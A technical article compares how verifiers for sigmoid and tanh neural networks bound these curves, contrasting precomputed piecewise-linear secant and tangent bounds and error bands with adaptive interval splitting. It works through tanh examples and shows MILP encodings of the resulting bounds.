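# Fixed piecewise-linear bounds versus adaptive interval splitting in the verification of sigmoid and tanh networks

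## What a verifier must prove about a network with sigmoid or tanh units

Neural network verification tries to prove that a trained network behaves acceptably on every input in a given set. Testing cannot prove this, because the set usually contains infinitely many inputs. The difficulty of the proof depends heavily on the activation function, the nonlinear function that each neuron applies to its input. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(z, 0), consists of two straight pieces, so solvers for linear constraints can represent it exactly. The sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) are smooth curves, which those solvers can only enclose between straight lines. Verifiers differ in how and when they place these lines.

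### The verification problem

A feed-forward network computes a function f layer by layer. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies its activation function. The number that enters the activation function is the neuron's pre-activation. In the simplest verification problem the network has one output, each input ranges over an interval, so that the allowed inputs form a box X, and the claim to prove is

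f(x) ≤ c for every x in X.

A counterexample is an x in the box with f(x) > c. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) takes an aircraft collision-avoidance example from earlier work. The inputs describe two aircraft at least 55,947 feet apart, one fast and one slow, and the claim is that the network's score for doing nothing stays below 1,500.

This form is more general than it looks. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, show how to reduce any Boolean combination of linear inequalities on the outputs to a question about the sign of a single output by adding layers at the end of the network. Robustness of an image classifier also fits this form. The box holds all images that differ from a given photograph by at most ε in each pixel, and the claim is that no wrong label scores higher than the right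 one.

A toy network from the same paper, with the sign of its output reversed here, has two inputs x₁ and x₂, each in [−2, 2], and two hidden neurons with pre-activations t = x₁ + x₂ and −t. The network's output is the sum of the two neurons' outputs. With ReLU units, that sum equals |x₁ + x₂|, which never exceeds 4. The claim that the output stays below 5 is therefore true, but a verifier has to prove it without trying every input.

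### Pre-activation intervals

Almost every method begins by finding a pre-activation interval for each neuron, which is a range [l, u] proven to contain the neuron's pre-activation for every input in the box. The method that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic. It finds the largest value of a weighted sum by using the upper end of each input's interval where the weight is positive and the lower end where it is negative, and it finds the smallest value by doing the reverse. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh never decrease, so an activation function g turns the interval [l, u] into [g(l), g(u)], which is then used to calculate the intervals in the next layer.

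In the toy network, both pre-activations have the interval [−4, 4], which is exact. Each ReLU output therefore lies in [0, 4], and interval arithmetic gives [0, 8] for the sum, although the true maximum is 4. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic ignores that the two pre-activations are negatives of each other, so it allows both neurons to reach 4 at once. The intervals are sound, since they include every value the network can produce, but they don't prove the claim f < 5.

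Loose intervals slow down the later stages of verification. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, measured this effect on a ReLU classifier of handwritten digits. Their solver averaged 0.08 seconds per image with intervals computed for the small box around each test image, and 56 seconds with intervals computed for the whole space of valid images. The number of subproblems it searched per image rose from two to about 650.

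### Two curves and one kink

The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) takes values between 0 and 1, and the hyperbolic tangent tanh(z) = (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ)/(eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ) takes values between −1 and 1. Since tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1, the two curves have the same S shape at different scales. Both are convex (bending upwards) for negative z and concave (bending downwards) for positive z. They are steepest at the inflection point, z = 0, where the slope is 1/4 for the sigmoid and 1 for tanh. Far from zero they flatten into tails. At z = 5, the sigmoid is 0.993 and its slope is below 0.007.

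ReLU has a kink at zero and is straight on both sides. If a neuron's interval [l, u] lies entirely on one side, the neuron is linear over the whole box and needs no special treatment. Otherwise, one variable a that may only be 0 or 1 suffices. Tjeng and colleagues write the unit's output y in terms of its pre-activation z as

y ≥ z, y ≥ 0, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a), a ∈ {0, 1}.

Setting a = 1 reduces the first and last constraints to y = z, so y ≥ 0 requires z ≥ 0. Setting a = 0 forces y = 0, so y ≥ z requires z ≤ 0. The constraints permit exactly the points on the graph of ReLU.

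A smooth unit has no exact encoding in linear constraints and finitely many binary variables. Once every binary variable has a value, only linear constraints remain, and the points (z, y) that satisfy them form a region with straight edges, perhaps a single segment or a single point. The full encoding therefore describes a finite union of such regions. The graph of ReLU over [l, u] has this form because it is a union of two segments. The graph of the sigmoid contains no straight segment, so a finite union of these regions either misses part of the curve or includes points off it, and only the second error is acceptable in a proof.

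### Enclosing a curve with chords and tangents

A relaxation is a set of constraints that allows every true behaviour of the network and possibly some false ones. For a single neuron, the usual relaxation is two lines. In *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022) require a lower line h_L and an upper line h_U with h_L(z) ≤ σ(z) ≤ h_U(z) for every z in [l, u].

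Where the curve is concave, the straight line between two of its points (a chord) runs below it and any tangent runs above it. Where the curve is convex, the reverse holds. On an interval that stays on one side of zero, the chord between the endpoints therefore gives one bound, and a tangent at any point in the interval gives the other. On an interval that straddles zero, the chord between the endpoints can cross the curve. A common remedy is a line that starts at one endpoint and is tangent to the curve further along. On [−2, 2], for example, the line 0.204z + 0.527 bounds the sigmoid from above, meeting it at −2 and touching it near 0.92.

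The tightness of the enclosure depends on the width of the interval. On [0, 1], the chord of the sigmoid and the tangent parallel to it are only 0.007 apart. On [0, 4], an interval four times as wide, they are 0.141 apart, a gap twenty times as large. The gap grows because the curve is nearly straight over a short interval, but over a long one the two lines must enclose both its steep middle and its flat tail.

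With sigmoid units, the output of the toy network is σ(t) + σ(−t), which equals 1 for every input. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1.96. The best upper line for the sigmoid on [−4, 4] is about 0.145z + 0.600. Adding the two neurons' lines cancels the terms in t and gives an upper bound of 1.20, so keeping track of t removes most of the error. The remaining 0.20 comes from the sigmoid's curvature, and no single upper line per neuron can remove it.

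### MILP, LP relaxation and branch-and-bound

A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) maximises or minimises a linear expression under linear constraints, with some of the variables restricted to integers. To verify f(x) ≤ c, a verifier writes the network's layers as constraints and maximises the output variable over the box. This gives the true maximum of f for a ReLU network, but only an upper bound for a sigmoid network, because the constraints enclose the sigmoid curves instead of reproducing them. Solving MILPs is NP-hard, and no known algorithm avoids exponential running time in the worst case. In practice, running time depends heavily on how many integer variables the solver has to decide. Tjeng and colleagues were able to verify ReLU networks with more than 100,000 units partly because most of those units stayed on one side of the kink and needed no binary variable.

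Letting each binary variable take any value between 0 and 1 turns the MILP into its LP relaxation, a linear program that solvers handle quickly. Its maximum is at least as large as the MILP's, so if it is at most c, the claim holds without a search. For a ReLU unit, the relaxation fills in the triangle between the graph and the chord u(z − l)/(u − l). In the ReLU version of the toy network, the two chords are (t + 4)/2 and (4 − t)/2, which add up to 4, so the LP relaxation alone proves the claim that interval arithmetic could not. Many verifiers avoid using a general LP solver. As *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) explains, they keep exactly two linear constraints per activation function. They can then substitute the lines through the network layer by layer, which is called linear bound propagation.

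Verifiers use branch-and-bound when the relaxation is too loose to settle the claim. The algorithm splits the problem into subproblems that together cover all cases, computes a bound for each, discards those whose bound settles the claim, and splits the rest again. MILP solvers use it too, branching on integer variables, and *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) describes it as the basis of many state-of-the-art verifiers.

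Splitting a ReLU at zero eliminates that neuron's error because the function is linear on each side, but splitting a sigmoid leaves two shorter curves. Suppose we want to prove that f ≤ 1.15 for the sigmoid version of the toy network. The first bound, 1.20, is too weak, so we split at t = 0. For t in [0, 4], the first neuron's sigmoid is concave, so a tangent bounds it from above. The second neuron's input, −t, lies in [−4, 0], where the sigmoid is convex, so a chord bounds it from above. The sum of these two bounds is at most 1.142. The other half is symmetric, so one split proves the claim. Proving f ≤ 1.1 would take more splits. The claim f ≤ 1 is also true, but no finite number of splits proves it, because over any interval of positive width the bounding lines are strictly above the curve somewhere.

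### Sound, complete, and the false counterexample

Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, separate properties that are easy to run together. A verifier is sound if, whenever it reports that a claim holds, the claim does hold. It is complete if it never answers "unknown" and every violation it reports is real. Whether it always stops is a further matter, which they call termination. Relaxations preserve soundness, because a claim that holds for every behaviour in the larger set also holds for the network's own. They sacrifice completeness. (Soundness here concerns real-number arithmetic; Albarghouthi cites work in which networks verified that way turned out not to be robust under the rounding of actual machine arithmetic.)

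When the relaxed problem contains a point with output above c, the real network may not produce that output. Checking this by running the network on the point's input x takes little compute. If f(x) > c, x is a true counterexample and the claim is false. If f(x) ≤ c, the point is a false counterexample, and the claim remains open because another input might still violate it.

Zhang and colleagues describe a small network with two inputs in [−1, 1] and two sigmoid neurons, each with pre-activation interval [−2, 2]. The claim to prove is that one label always outscores the other. Using the tangents at the two ends of the interval as bounds, they prove a margin of at least 0.177. When they use a pair of lines much closer to the curve, 0.055 apart instead of about 0.34, the computed margin falls to −0.079. Any violation in this second relaxation is false, since the first has already proved the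 claim. The example also shows that a closer fit at each neuron does not guarantee a tighter bound at the output.

Complete verification of ReLU networks is possible in principle, because *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) proves that an algorithm can decide every property in a broad logical language built on linear arithmetic. Nobody knows whether complete verification is possible for sigmoid and tanh networks. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proved that exact verification of these networks is equivalent to a question Tarski posed in the 1950s, whether any algorithm can decide all statements about the real numbers with addition, multiplication, order and the exponential function. A positive answer follows from Schanuel's conjecture in number theory, which *On the elementary theory of the real exponential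 field* (Berarducci and Gallinaro, 2026) still had to assume.

The obstacle is exactness, which engineers rarely need. *Verisig* (2018), a paper on control systems with sigmoid networks, points out that the problem becomes decidable once every constraint may be off by a small fixed tolerance. In the toy network, this means proving f ≤ 1.001 instead of f ≤ 1, and that proof takes a large but finite number of cuts.

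### When to cut

A verifier for sigmoid or tanh networks therefore has to choose where and when to split the pre-activation intervals. OVERT, a tool that computes piecewise-linear upper and lower bounds for smooth functions, makes all its splits in advance, and the solver chooses among the resulting pieces. This fixes the accuracy before the search begins, and the model includes every piece for every curve, even for curves where two lines would have been enough. GenBaB, a branch-and-bound verifier for general nonlinear functions, instead starts with one line above and one below each curve and splits an interval only where the search finds the bound too loose. Its starting model is small, but each split creates new subproblems that need their own bounds, and a poorly chosen split can double the work without tightening the output bound by much.

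## How piecewise-linear upper and lower bounds are computed in advance

A verifier that makes all its splits in advance needs a rule for placing them. For each neuron, the rule takes the activation function g and the pre-activation interval [l, u] and produces piecewise-linear upper and lower bounds. *OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) gives one such rule, designed for the sines, powers and exponentials in the equations of motion of controlled systems, and bounds smooth activation functions in the same way. Another method fits a single piecewise-linear function to the curve and adds a margin of constant height above and below it.

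### Chains of secants and tangents

OVERT first divides the interval wherever the function changes between convex and concave. For the sigmoid and tanh, this happens only at zero, so an interval that straddles zero is split into [l, 0] and [0, u], and any other interval stays whole. On each resulting interval, both the upper and the lower bound have n linear pieces, where the user chooses n.

To the left of zero, where the curve is convex, the upper bound is a chain of secants, which join points on the curve, and the lower bound is a chain of tangents. To the right of zero, where the curve is concave, the tangents form the upper bound and the secants form the lower bound. This method is standard, and *Relaxation via Separable Estimators* (2026) uses it in general-purpose global optimisation.

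OVERT's built-in list of functions includes tanh but not the sigmoid. This omission hardly matters because the sigmoid is a rescaled and shifted tanh. Bounds for tanh on [l/2, u/2] become bounds for the sigmoid on [l, u] when they are stretched to twice the width, halved in height and raised by ½.

### Placing the breakpoints of a secant bound

Take a convex stretch [a, b] with breakpoints a = z₀ < z₁ < … < zₙ = b. The secant bound passes through the curve at each of them. Sidrane and colleagues choose the interior breakpoints so that the area between the bound and the curve is as small as possible. The area under the curve itself does not depend on the breakpoints, so it is enough to minimise the area under the chords, which is a sum of trapezoids:

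Σ ½ [g(zᵢ₋₁) + g(zᵢ)] (zᵢ − zᵢ₋₁).

Only two trapezoids contain a particular zᵢ. Setting the derivative of their sum to zero leaves

g′(zᵢ) = [g(zᵢ₊₁) − g(zᵢ₋₁)] / (zᵢ₊₁ − zᵢ₋₁).

In words, the slope of the curve at each breakpoint equals the slope of the chord that joins the two neighbouring breakpoints.

If a breakpoint's two neighbours are fixed, adding the breakpoint on the curve cuts a triangle off the region between the curve and the chord joining the neighbours. The best breakpoint cuts off the largest triangle. Since the chord is the triangle's fixed base, the area is largest where the curve is farthest from the chord, and there the curve's tangent is parallel to the chord.

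This argument proves that the condition gives the minimum when there is only one interior breakpoint. If there are several, each could be in the best position given its neighbours without the whole set being the best. Sidrane and colleagues do not prove the general case, but they report that the solutions they found appeared to be minima.

### Placing the tangents

Where the curve is concave, the upper bound consists of tangents. Constructing it requires choosing where each tangent touches the curve and where one tangent ends and the next begins.

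For a single piece [zᵢ₋₁, zᵢ], the best point of contact is the midpoint. The area under a straight line over an interval equals the interval's width times the line's height at the midpoint, so the best tangent is the one that is lowest there. Tangents to a concave function lie on or above it, so no tangent can be lower than the curve at the midpoint. The tangent that touches the curve at the midpoint has the same height as the curve there, and if the function is strictly concave, every other tangent is higher at that point.

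Write mᵢ for the midpoint of piece i. The total area under the bound is then Σ g(mᵢ)(zᵢ − zᵢ₋₁), and setting its derivative with respect to zᵢ to zero gives

g(mᵢ) + g′(mᵢ)(zᵢ − mᵢ) = g(mᵢ₊₁) + g′(mᵢ₊₁)(zᵢ − mᵢ₊₁).

The left and right sides are the heights at zᵢ of the tangents from the pieces to its left and right, respectively. The condition therefore puts each breakpoint where neighbouring tangents cross, which makes the bound continuous without any further constraint. As with the secants, Sidrane and colleagues observed that solutions of these equations were minima but left the proof for arbitrary concave functions open.

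OVERT writes each bound as one formula made of maxima and minima, so the bound must be continuous. If the first tangent touched the curve at the midpoint of its piece, it would be above the curve at a, whereas a secant bound on the adjoining stretch ends on the curve. The upper bound would then jump at the inflection point. OVERT therefore makes the first tangent touch the curve at a and the last one touch at b. Only the tangents in between touch at the midpoints of their pieces, so none do when n = 2.

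### The tanh example

Sidrane and colleagues illustrate the construction with tanh on [−π/2, π/2] and two pieces per stretch. At the right end, tanh(π/2) = 0.917.

On the left half, the upper bound consists of two secants that meet at a breakpoint z₁. The chord from −π/2 to 0 has slope 0.917/1.571 = 0.584. The derivative of tanh is 1 − tanh², and setting it equal to this slope at z₁ gives tanh²(z₁) = 0.416, so tanh(z₁) = −0.645 and z₁ = −0.767.

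On the right half the upper bound consists of the tangents at the two ends. The tangent at 0 is y = z, the tangent at π/2 is y = 0.159z + 0.668, and they cross at z = 0.794. The complete upper bound joins five points:

(−1.571, −0.917), (−0.767, −0.645), (0, 0), (0.794, 0.794), (1.571, 0.917).

Because tanh is symmetric about the origin, the lower bound is the piecewise-linear upper bound rotated by 180° about that point. Its interior breakpoints are at −0.794, 0 and 0.767.

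Two pieces per half illustrate the method clearly but give a rather loose bound. The upper bound's largest gap is 0.133, at 0.794, where the curve has height 0.661. On the left half, the secants stay within 0.044 of the curve, a third of that gap. Most of the difference comes from requiring the tangents on the right half to touch the curve at the ends of that half. Tangents that touched at the midpoints of their pieces would cross near 0.757 and stay within 0.051 of the curve, but they would start at a height of 0.032 at zero, making the bound discontinuous. Adding a third piece reduces the largest gap on the right half from 0.133 to 0.038, because the middle tangent can touch the curve where it tightens the bound most.

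### What happens when the breakpoints are slightly wrong

OVERT finds the breakpoints with a numerical equation solver, which can stop at an inaccurate solution. A loose bound is acceptable, but one that crosses the curve would invalidate the proof.

Secant bounds are sound even if the breakpoints don't satisfy the optimality condition, because a chord between any two points of a convex curve lies above the curve between them. If the solver in the example returned −0.3 instead of −0.767, the largest gap on the left half would triple to 0.13, but the bound would still be sound.

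Tangents also stay on the correct side of the curve, but they may no longer meet at the breakpoint. If the solver puts the right-hand breakpoint at 0.7, the tangent from zero has height 0.700 there and the tangent from π/2 has height 0.779, so the bound jumps. Sidrane and colleagues remove the jump by giving the breakpoint the larger of the two heights and redrawing the pieces through it. Each redrawn piece lies on or above the tangent it replaces, which keeps the upper bound valid. If they used 0.700 instead, the piece that runs to (1.571, 0.917) would pass below the curve, by about 0.011 at z = 1.4. For a lower bound, they take the smaller height.

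Rounding errors can also make a bound invalid. Secants touch the curve at every breakpoint and tangents touch it once per piece, so an error in the last digit at those points could put the bound on the wrong side of the curve. OVERT therefore shifts the upper bound up by a small amount ε and the lower bound down by the same amount. In the bounds that Sidrane and colleagues print for the sine function, ε is 0.01, far more than double-precision rounding requires. The shift widens the enclosure by 2ε everywhere, including where the bounds would otherwise be exact.

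### One function and an error band

Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions*, compute one piecewise-linear function ĝ per neuron, together with a number e that is at least as large as its greatest distance from g on the interval. The neuron's output y then satisfies

y = ĝ(z) + ε, −e ≤ ε ≤ e,

where ε is now a variable that the MILP solver may set anywhere in its range. The upper and lower bounds are two parallel copies of ĝ, one e above it and one e below. Schwartz and colleagues tested the method on Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, in which every unit has its own learned activation curve, but it applies to any differentiable activation function whose slope the verifier can bound, including the sigmoid and tanh.

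With this form, the verifier does not need to separate convex from concave stretches, which helps with learned curves that bend back and forth many times. Soundness depends entirely on e. If e is smaller than the true largest error, the model omits some of the neuron's real behaviour.

The largest error at any point determines the height of the whole band, so the natural aim is to minimise that error. Schwartz and colleagues do this with a dynamic programme that goes back to Richard Bellman, keeping every breakpoint on the curve. Bellman's original version, described in *A Refined Algorithm for Curve Fitting by Segmented Straight Lines* (2018), minimised squared error and allowed only a finite set of heights at each breakpoint.

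They take the interval as [−L, L] and lay a grid over it with spacing Δ = 2L/J, numbering the grid points from 0 to J. Breakpoints may lie only on grid points. Let E(p, j) be the error of a single piece: the largest difference, over the grid points from p to j, between the curve and the chord that joins its values at p and j. Let V(p, j, q) be the smallest achievable largest error from p to the right end of the interval, using at most q pieces, when the first piece ends at j or later. Then

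V(p, j, q) = min { max [E(p, j), V(j, j+1, q−1)], V(p, j+1, q) }.

The first option ends the current piece at j and covers the rest with one fewer piece. The second extends the piece by at least one more grid step. If no pieces remain, V is infinite. If j is at the right end, V is the error of the single piece from p to J. The answer for k pieces is V(0, 1, k). The recursion works because the best way to cover the remainder depends only on where it starts and how many pieces are left, so the program can store and reuse each answer.

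Schwartz and colleagues give the running time as O(J³k). The table has on the order of J²k entries, and evaluating a single-piece error takes up to J steps. With a thousand grid steps (J) and five pieces (k), that comes to billions of elementary operations per curve, whereas OVERT solves a handful of equations. But the stored answers also give, with little more computation, the smallest error for every number of pieces up to k, and Schwartz and colleagues use these errors to divide a budget of pieces among the neurons.

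The grid leaves a gap in the proof because the error between grid points may exceed the error on them. Schwartz and colleagues prove that the excess is at most (c + s)Δ, where c is the steepest slope of ĝ and s the steepest slope of g. For tanh on [−π/2, π/2] with a thousand steps, this correction adds about 0.006 to e. It is very cautious, since tanh bends so gently that the true excess is below one millionth. They left the correction out of their experiments because they found it negligible in the cases they checked by hand. Omitting it is probably harmless in practice, but a verifier that is claimed to be sound should include some version of it.

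### The same curve with an error band

*Optimal breakpoint selection method for piecewise linear approximation* (2024) proves that when the breakpoints minimize the maximum error, every piece has the same largest error. If one piece had a larger error than its neighbour, moving their shared breakpoint to shorten that piece would lower the maximum.

For tanh on [−π/2, π/2], three pieces with breakpoints at ±0.765 meet this condition, each with an error of 0.043. An extra breakpoint at zero, where OVERT always has one, would have no effect here because the chords on either side of it would form a single straight line.

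Keeping the breakpoints on the curve makes the error margin larger than necessary. On [0, 1], the chord of the sigmoid lies below the curve by up to 0.007. A band around this chord must allow 0.007 in both directions, although the curve never goes below the chord. Raising the line by half the gap reduces the margin to 0.0035. *Continuous Piecewise Linear Delta-Approximations for Univariate Functions* (Rebennack and Kallrath, 2014) therefore lets the approximation leave the curve at its breakpoints. It also shows that one approximation is enough to obtain both bounds, because shifting the tightest approximation up or down by its largest error gives the upper or lower bound with the smallest possible largest error. For the three-piece approximation of tanh, choosing the heights freely reduces the error from 0.043 to 0.025 and puts the breakpoints near ±0.72.

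The table compares the resulting enclosures of tanh on [−π/2, π/2], without OVERT's outward shift. Height is the vertical distance between the upper and lower bounds.

| Construction | Pieces | Largest height | Area between the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OVERT, two pieces per stretch | 4 upper, 4 lower | 0.140 | 0.209 |
| Error band, breakpoints on the curve | 3 shared | 0.087 | 0.272 |
| Error band, free heights | 3 shared | 0.049 | 0.155 |

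OVERT's bounds enclose less area than the band of Schwartz and colleagues but are looser at their worst point. The band with free heights does better on both measures with fewer pieces, even though OVERT is designed to minimise area. This result is partly due to the example, because OVERT's fixed end tangents worsen its bounds most when there are two pieces per stretch.

The designs differ less on short pieces. If a piece has width w and the curvature |g″| is nearly constant at κ, the area between the curve and a secant is κw³/12, and the area between the curve and a midpoint tangent is κw³/24, so the two bounds enclose κw³/8. A band with free heights is κw²/8 tall over the same width, so it encloses the same area. A band with its breakpoints on the curve encloses twice as much.

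### Area or largest error

Reducing the area between the bounds can increase their largest distance from the curve. *Computing Area-Tight Piece-Wise Linear Overestimators, Underestimators and Tubes for Univariate Functions* (Kallrath and Rebennack, 2014) gives an example for tanh on [−5, 5], using upper and lower bounds that share their breakpoints. Going from four breakpoints to five, including the endpoints, reduced the minimum area between the bounds from 0.997 to 0.707 but increased the largest distance from either bound to the curve from 0.154 to 0.174. A free-height band with three pieces, the same number as in the four-breakpoint case, keeps both bounds within 0.126 of the curve but encloses an area of 1.26.

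They also point out that an approximation that minimises area, unlike one that minimises the largest error, does not remain optimal when shifted to one side of the curve. The shift must be large enough to clear the worst point, so it moves the bound further than necessary elsewhere. Separate upper and lower bounds avoid this but need more breakpoints. For tanh, Kallrath and Rebennack found that sharing breakpoints between the two bounds nearly halved the number of distinct breakpoints, but increased the area by 2% with four breakpoints and by 33% with five.

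Largest error is a better measure than area when the verifier needs a guarantee. A MILP solver searches for the highest output that the constraints allow, and that maximum may occur where a neuron's bound is loosest. A limit on the largest error holds at that point too, whereas a small area between the bound and the function can still include a tall, narrow gap. Codsi, Ngueveu and Gendron (2025) measure error point by point in *LinA* because they also want to solve nonlinear problems with MILP techniques.

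The argument for area is that other constraints often confine a neuron to part of its interval. Before the outward shift, OVERT's bounds are exact at −π/2, 0 and π/2 and tight near them, so they leave little room for error when a neuron is confined to those regions. The band allows the same error everywhere, even where ĝ coincides with the curve. Neither criterion measures the tightness of the bound on the network's output, which is what matters for verification. The example from Zhang and colleagues showed that a closer fit at each neuron can even make that bound worse.

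The methods also differ in computing time. Kallrath and Rebennack needed 1,858 seconds to compute their five-breakpoint enclosure of tanh, and the six-breakpoint one exceeded their time limit. Their program also allows bounds to cross the curve by up to 0.001, so a verifier would have to shift them outward before using them. Codsi and colleagues instead fix the permitted error and minimize the number of pieces. Their greedy algorithm works from left to right, making each piece as long as the error allows. This gives the fewest pieces because the pieces don't have to connect. It takes milliseconds on standard test functions for which an earlier method took dozens to hundreds of seconds.

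### The width of the pre-activation interval

All of these constructions depend on the starting interval. With a fixed number of pieces, each piece widens in proportion to the interval's width W. If the curvature stays similar, the largest error grows as W² and the area as W³.

The three-piece band for tanh with its breakpoints on the curve follows this rule closely at moderate widths. Halving the interval from [−π/2, π/2] to [−π/4, π/4] reduces the largest error from 0.043 to 0.011, about a quarter, and the enclosed area from 0.27 to 0.033, about an eighth. On [−5, 5], which is more than three times as wide as the original interval, the largest error is 0.109, about a quarter of what the square law would give, because a long straight piece fits the flat tails well. The enclosed area is 2.2, also about a quarter of what the cube law would give.

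Interval arithmetic tends to overestimate the range of neurons in deeper layers, so the same number of pieces must also cover pre-activations that the network never produces. Reusing a partition can also make the bounds looser than necessary. Schwartz and colleagues compute theirs once per network and apply it to every later query, so they don't have to rerun the dynamic programme for each proof. If a query restricts the inputs so that a neuron stays within [−π/4, π/4], the partition made for [−π/2, π/2] is still sound, but its margin remains 0.043, while a new partition with the same number of pieces would need only 0.011.

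## Writing the bounds as constraints with binary or SOS2 variables

A linear program cannot contain a piecewise-linear function directly, because the line that applies depends on where the pre-activation z falls. A MILP encodes this choice with extra variables, which can be set up in several ways. The resulting models all describe the same function once the integer variables have values, but they differ in size and in how loose they are before the solver fixes those values.

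The three-piece approximation of tanh on [−π/2, π/2] from the previous section serves as the example. It joins four points on the curve,

(−1.571, −0.917), (−0.765, −0.644), (0.765, 0.644), (1.571, 0.917),

and stays within 0.043 of tanh. The neuron's output is y = ŷ + ε with −0.043 ≤ ε ≤ 0.043, so the remaining task is to express ŷ = ĝ(z). Braun and Burlacu, in *Benchmarking Piecewise Linear Reformulations for MINLPs*, use the same bounded error variable for nonlinear optimisation problems in general.

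### Weights on the breakpoints

Any point on a line segment is a weighted average of the segment's two ends. The convex-combination form gives each breakpoint a weight:

z = −1.571λ₀ − 0.765λ₁ + 0.765λ₂ + 1.571λ₃

ŷ = −0.917λ₀ − 0.644λ₁ + 0.644λ₂ + 0.917λ₃

λ₀ + λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ = 1, with every λᵢ ≥ 0.

For z = 1, the weights λ₂ = 0.71 and λ₃ = 0.29 give ŷ = 0.72, which is correct. But λ₀ = 0.18 and λ₃ = 0.82 also give z = 1, and they give ŷ = 0.58, which lies on the long chord between the two endpoints. The SOS2 condition excludes such points by allowing at most two nonzero weights and requiring those two to be neighbours.

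Many MILP solvers accept the SOS2 condition directly and branch on it without binary variables. To branch at the breakpoint 0.765, for example, the solver sets λ₃ = 0 in one subproblem, so z ≤ 0.765, and λ₀ = λ₁ = 0 in the other, so z ≥ 0.765.

The alternative is to add one binary variable per piece:

λ₀ ≤ a₁, λ₁ ≤ a₁ + a₂, λ₂ ≤ a₂ + a₃, λ₃ ≤ a₃, a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 1.

Exactly one aᵢ equals 1, and only the weights at the two ends of that piece can then be positive.

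A neuron with separate upper and lower bounds needs only one set of weights. *Building Formulations for Piecewise Linear Relaxations of Nonlinear Functions* (Lyu, Hicks and Huchette, 2023) merges the two lists of breakpoints and uses a single SOS2 set for both bounds. Each bound is linear between neighbouring points of the merged list, so the same weights give the correct value on both. OVERT's upper and lower bounds for tanh with two pieces per stretch have three interior breakpoints each and share only the one at 0. The merged list therefore has seven points including the ends, which form six pieces.

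Merging can still create more pieces than necessary, because the model only has to keep y between the bounds, without computing the exact height of either. Lyu and colleagues therefore also encode the region between the bounds directly, as a chain of convex polygons. In their example, the region consists of eight triangles, so three binary variables are enough to select one. For the same bounds, the merged SOS2 set has 16 pieces and needs four binaries, while encoding the two bounds separately needs eight binaries.

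### Filling the pieces in order

The incremental form starts at the left endpoint and adds up the distance covered on each piece. The variable δᵢ is the fraction of piece i that lies to the left of z:

z = −1.571 + 0.806δ₁ + 1.530δ₂ + 0.806δ₃

ŷ = −0.917 + 0.273δ₁ + 1.288δ₂ + 0.273δ₃

1 ≥ δ₁ ≥ b₁ ≥ δ₂ ≥ b₂ ≥ δ₃ ≥ 0, with b₁, b₂ ∈ {0, 1}.

The chain of inequalities forces the pieces to fill in order. If b₁ = 0, then δ₂ and every later variable in the chain must be 0, so z lies on the first piece. If b₁ = 1, then δ₁ must be 1, so the first piece is full and z lies on the second or third. For z = 1, the values are b₁ = b₂ = 1, δ₁ = δ₂ = 1 and δ₃ = 0.29.

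The binary variable b₁ thus indicates whether the pre-activation z is to the left or right of −0.765, and b₂ does the same for 0.765. A function with n pieces has n − 1 interior breakpoints, so it needs n − 1 binary variables, one for each breakpoint.

### Numbering the pieces in binary

Since k binary variables can take 2ᵏ combinations of values, about log₂ n of them are enough to number n pieces. Huchette and Vielma (2017), in *Nonconvex piecewise linear functions*, write out such a logarithmic form for four pieces. Dropping its last breakpoint gives a version for three pieces, which keeps the weights λ₀ to λ₃ and the three equations above but replaces the aᵢ with two binaries, c₁ and c₂:

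λ₂ ≤ c₁, λ₀ ≤ 1 − c₁, λ₃ ≤ c₂, λ₀ + λ₁ ≤ 1 − c₂.

The codes (c₁, c₂) = (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) select the first, second and third pieces. The unused code (0, 1) is harmless because it leaves only λ₃, the right endpoint.

Neighbouring pieces must have codes that differ in a single digit, as in a Gray code. The weight λ₁ belongs to the first two pieces, whose codes differ only in c₁, so λ₁ must be allowed to be nonzero for either value of c₁ and appears only in a constraint on c₂. With ordinary binary counting, the codes of two neighbouring pieces could differ in every digit, and then no constraint on a single digit could include the weight of the breakpoint they share.

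With three pieces, the logarithmic and incremental forms both use two binaries. With 64 pieces, the logarithmic form needs six, while the incremental form needs 63. The number of weights still grows with the number of pieces, so the linear programs do not shrink in proportion to the number of binaries.

### The encodings inside network verifiers

Network verifiers have often taken a different route and built the piecewise-linear function out of operations that tools for ReLU networks already accept. Sidrane and colleagues write each OVERT bound as a sum of tent functions, one per breakpoint. A tent equals 1 at its own breakpoint and falls linearly to 0 at the neighbouring ones. For the breakpoint 0.765 it is

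β₂(z) = max(0, min((z + 0.765)/1.530, (1.571 − z)/0.806)),

and the whole function is ŷ = −0.917β₀ − 0.644β₁ + 0.644β₂ + 0.917β₃. The tents are the SOS2 weights again, now as explicit functions of z.

Each interior tent contains one max and one min, and each end tent contains only a max, so a function with n pieces has 2n of these operations. If each operation takes one binary variable, as in the ReLU encoding of Tjeng and colleagues that OVERT adapts, each bound needs 2n binaries. The tanh bounds, with four upper and four lower pieces, would need 16 in total. With the merged breakpoints, the incremental form would need five and the logarithmic form three.

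Schwartz and colleagues use ReLUs instead of tents. They prove that any continuous function with k ≥ 2 pieces is a constant plus a weighted sum of k ReLU terms. In the example,

ŷ = −0.644 − 0.339·ReLU(−0.765 − z) + 0.842·ReLU(z + 0.765) − 0.503·ReLU(z − 0.765).

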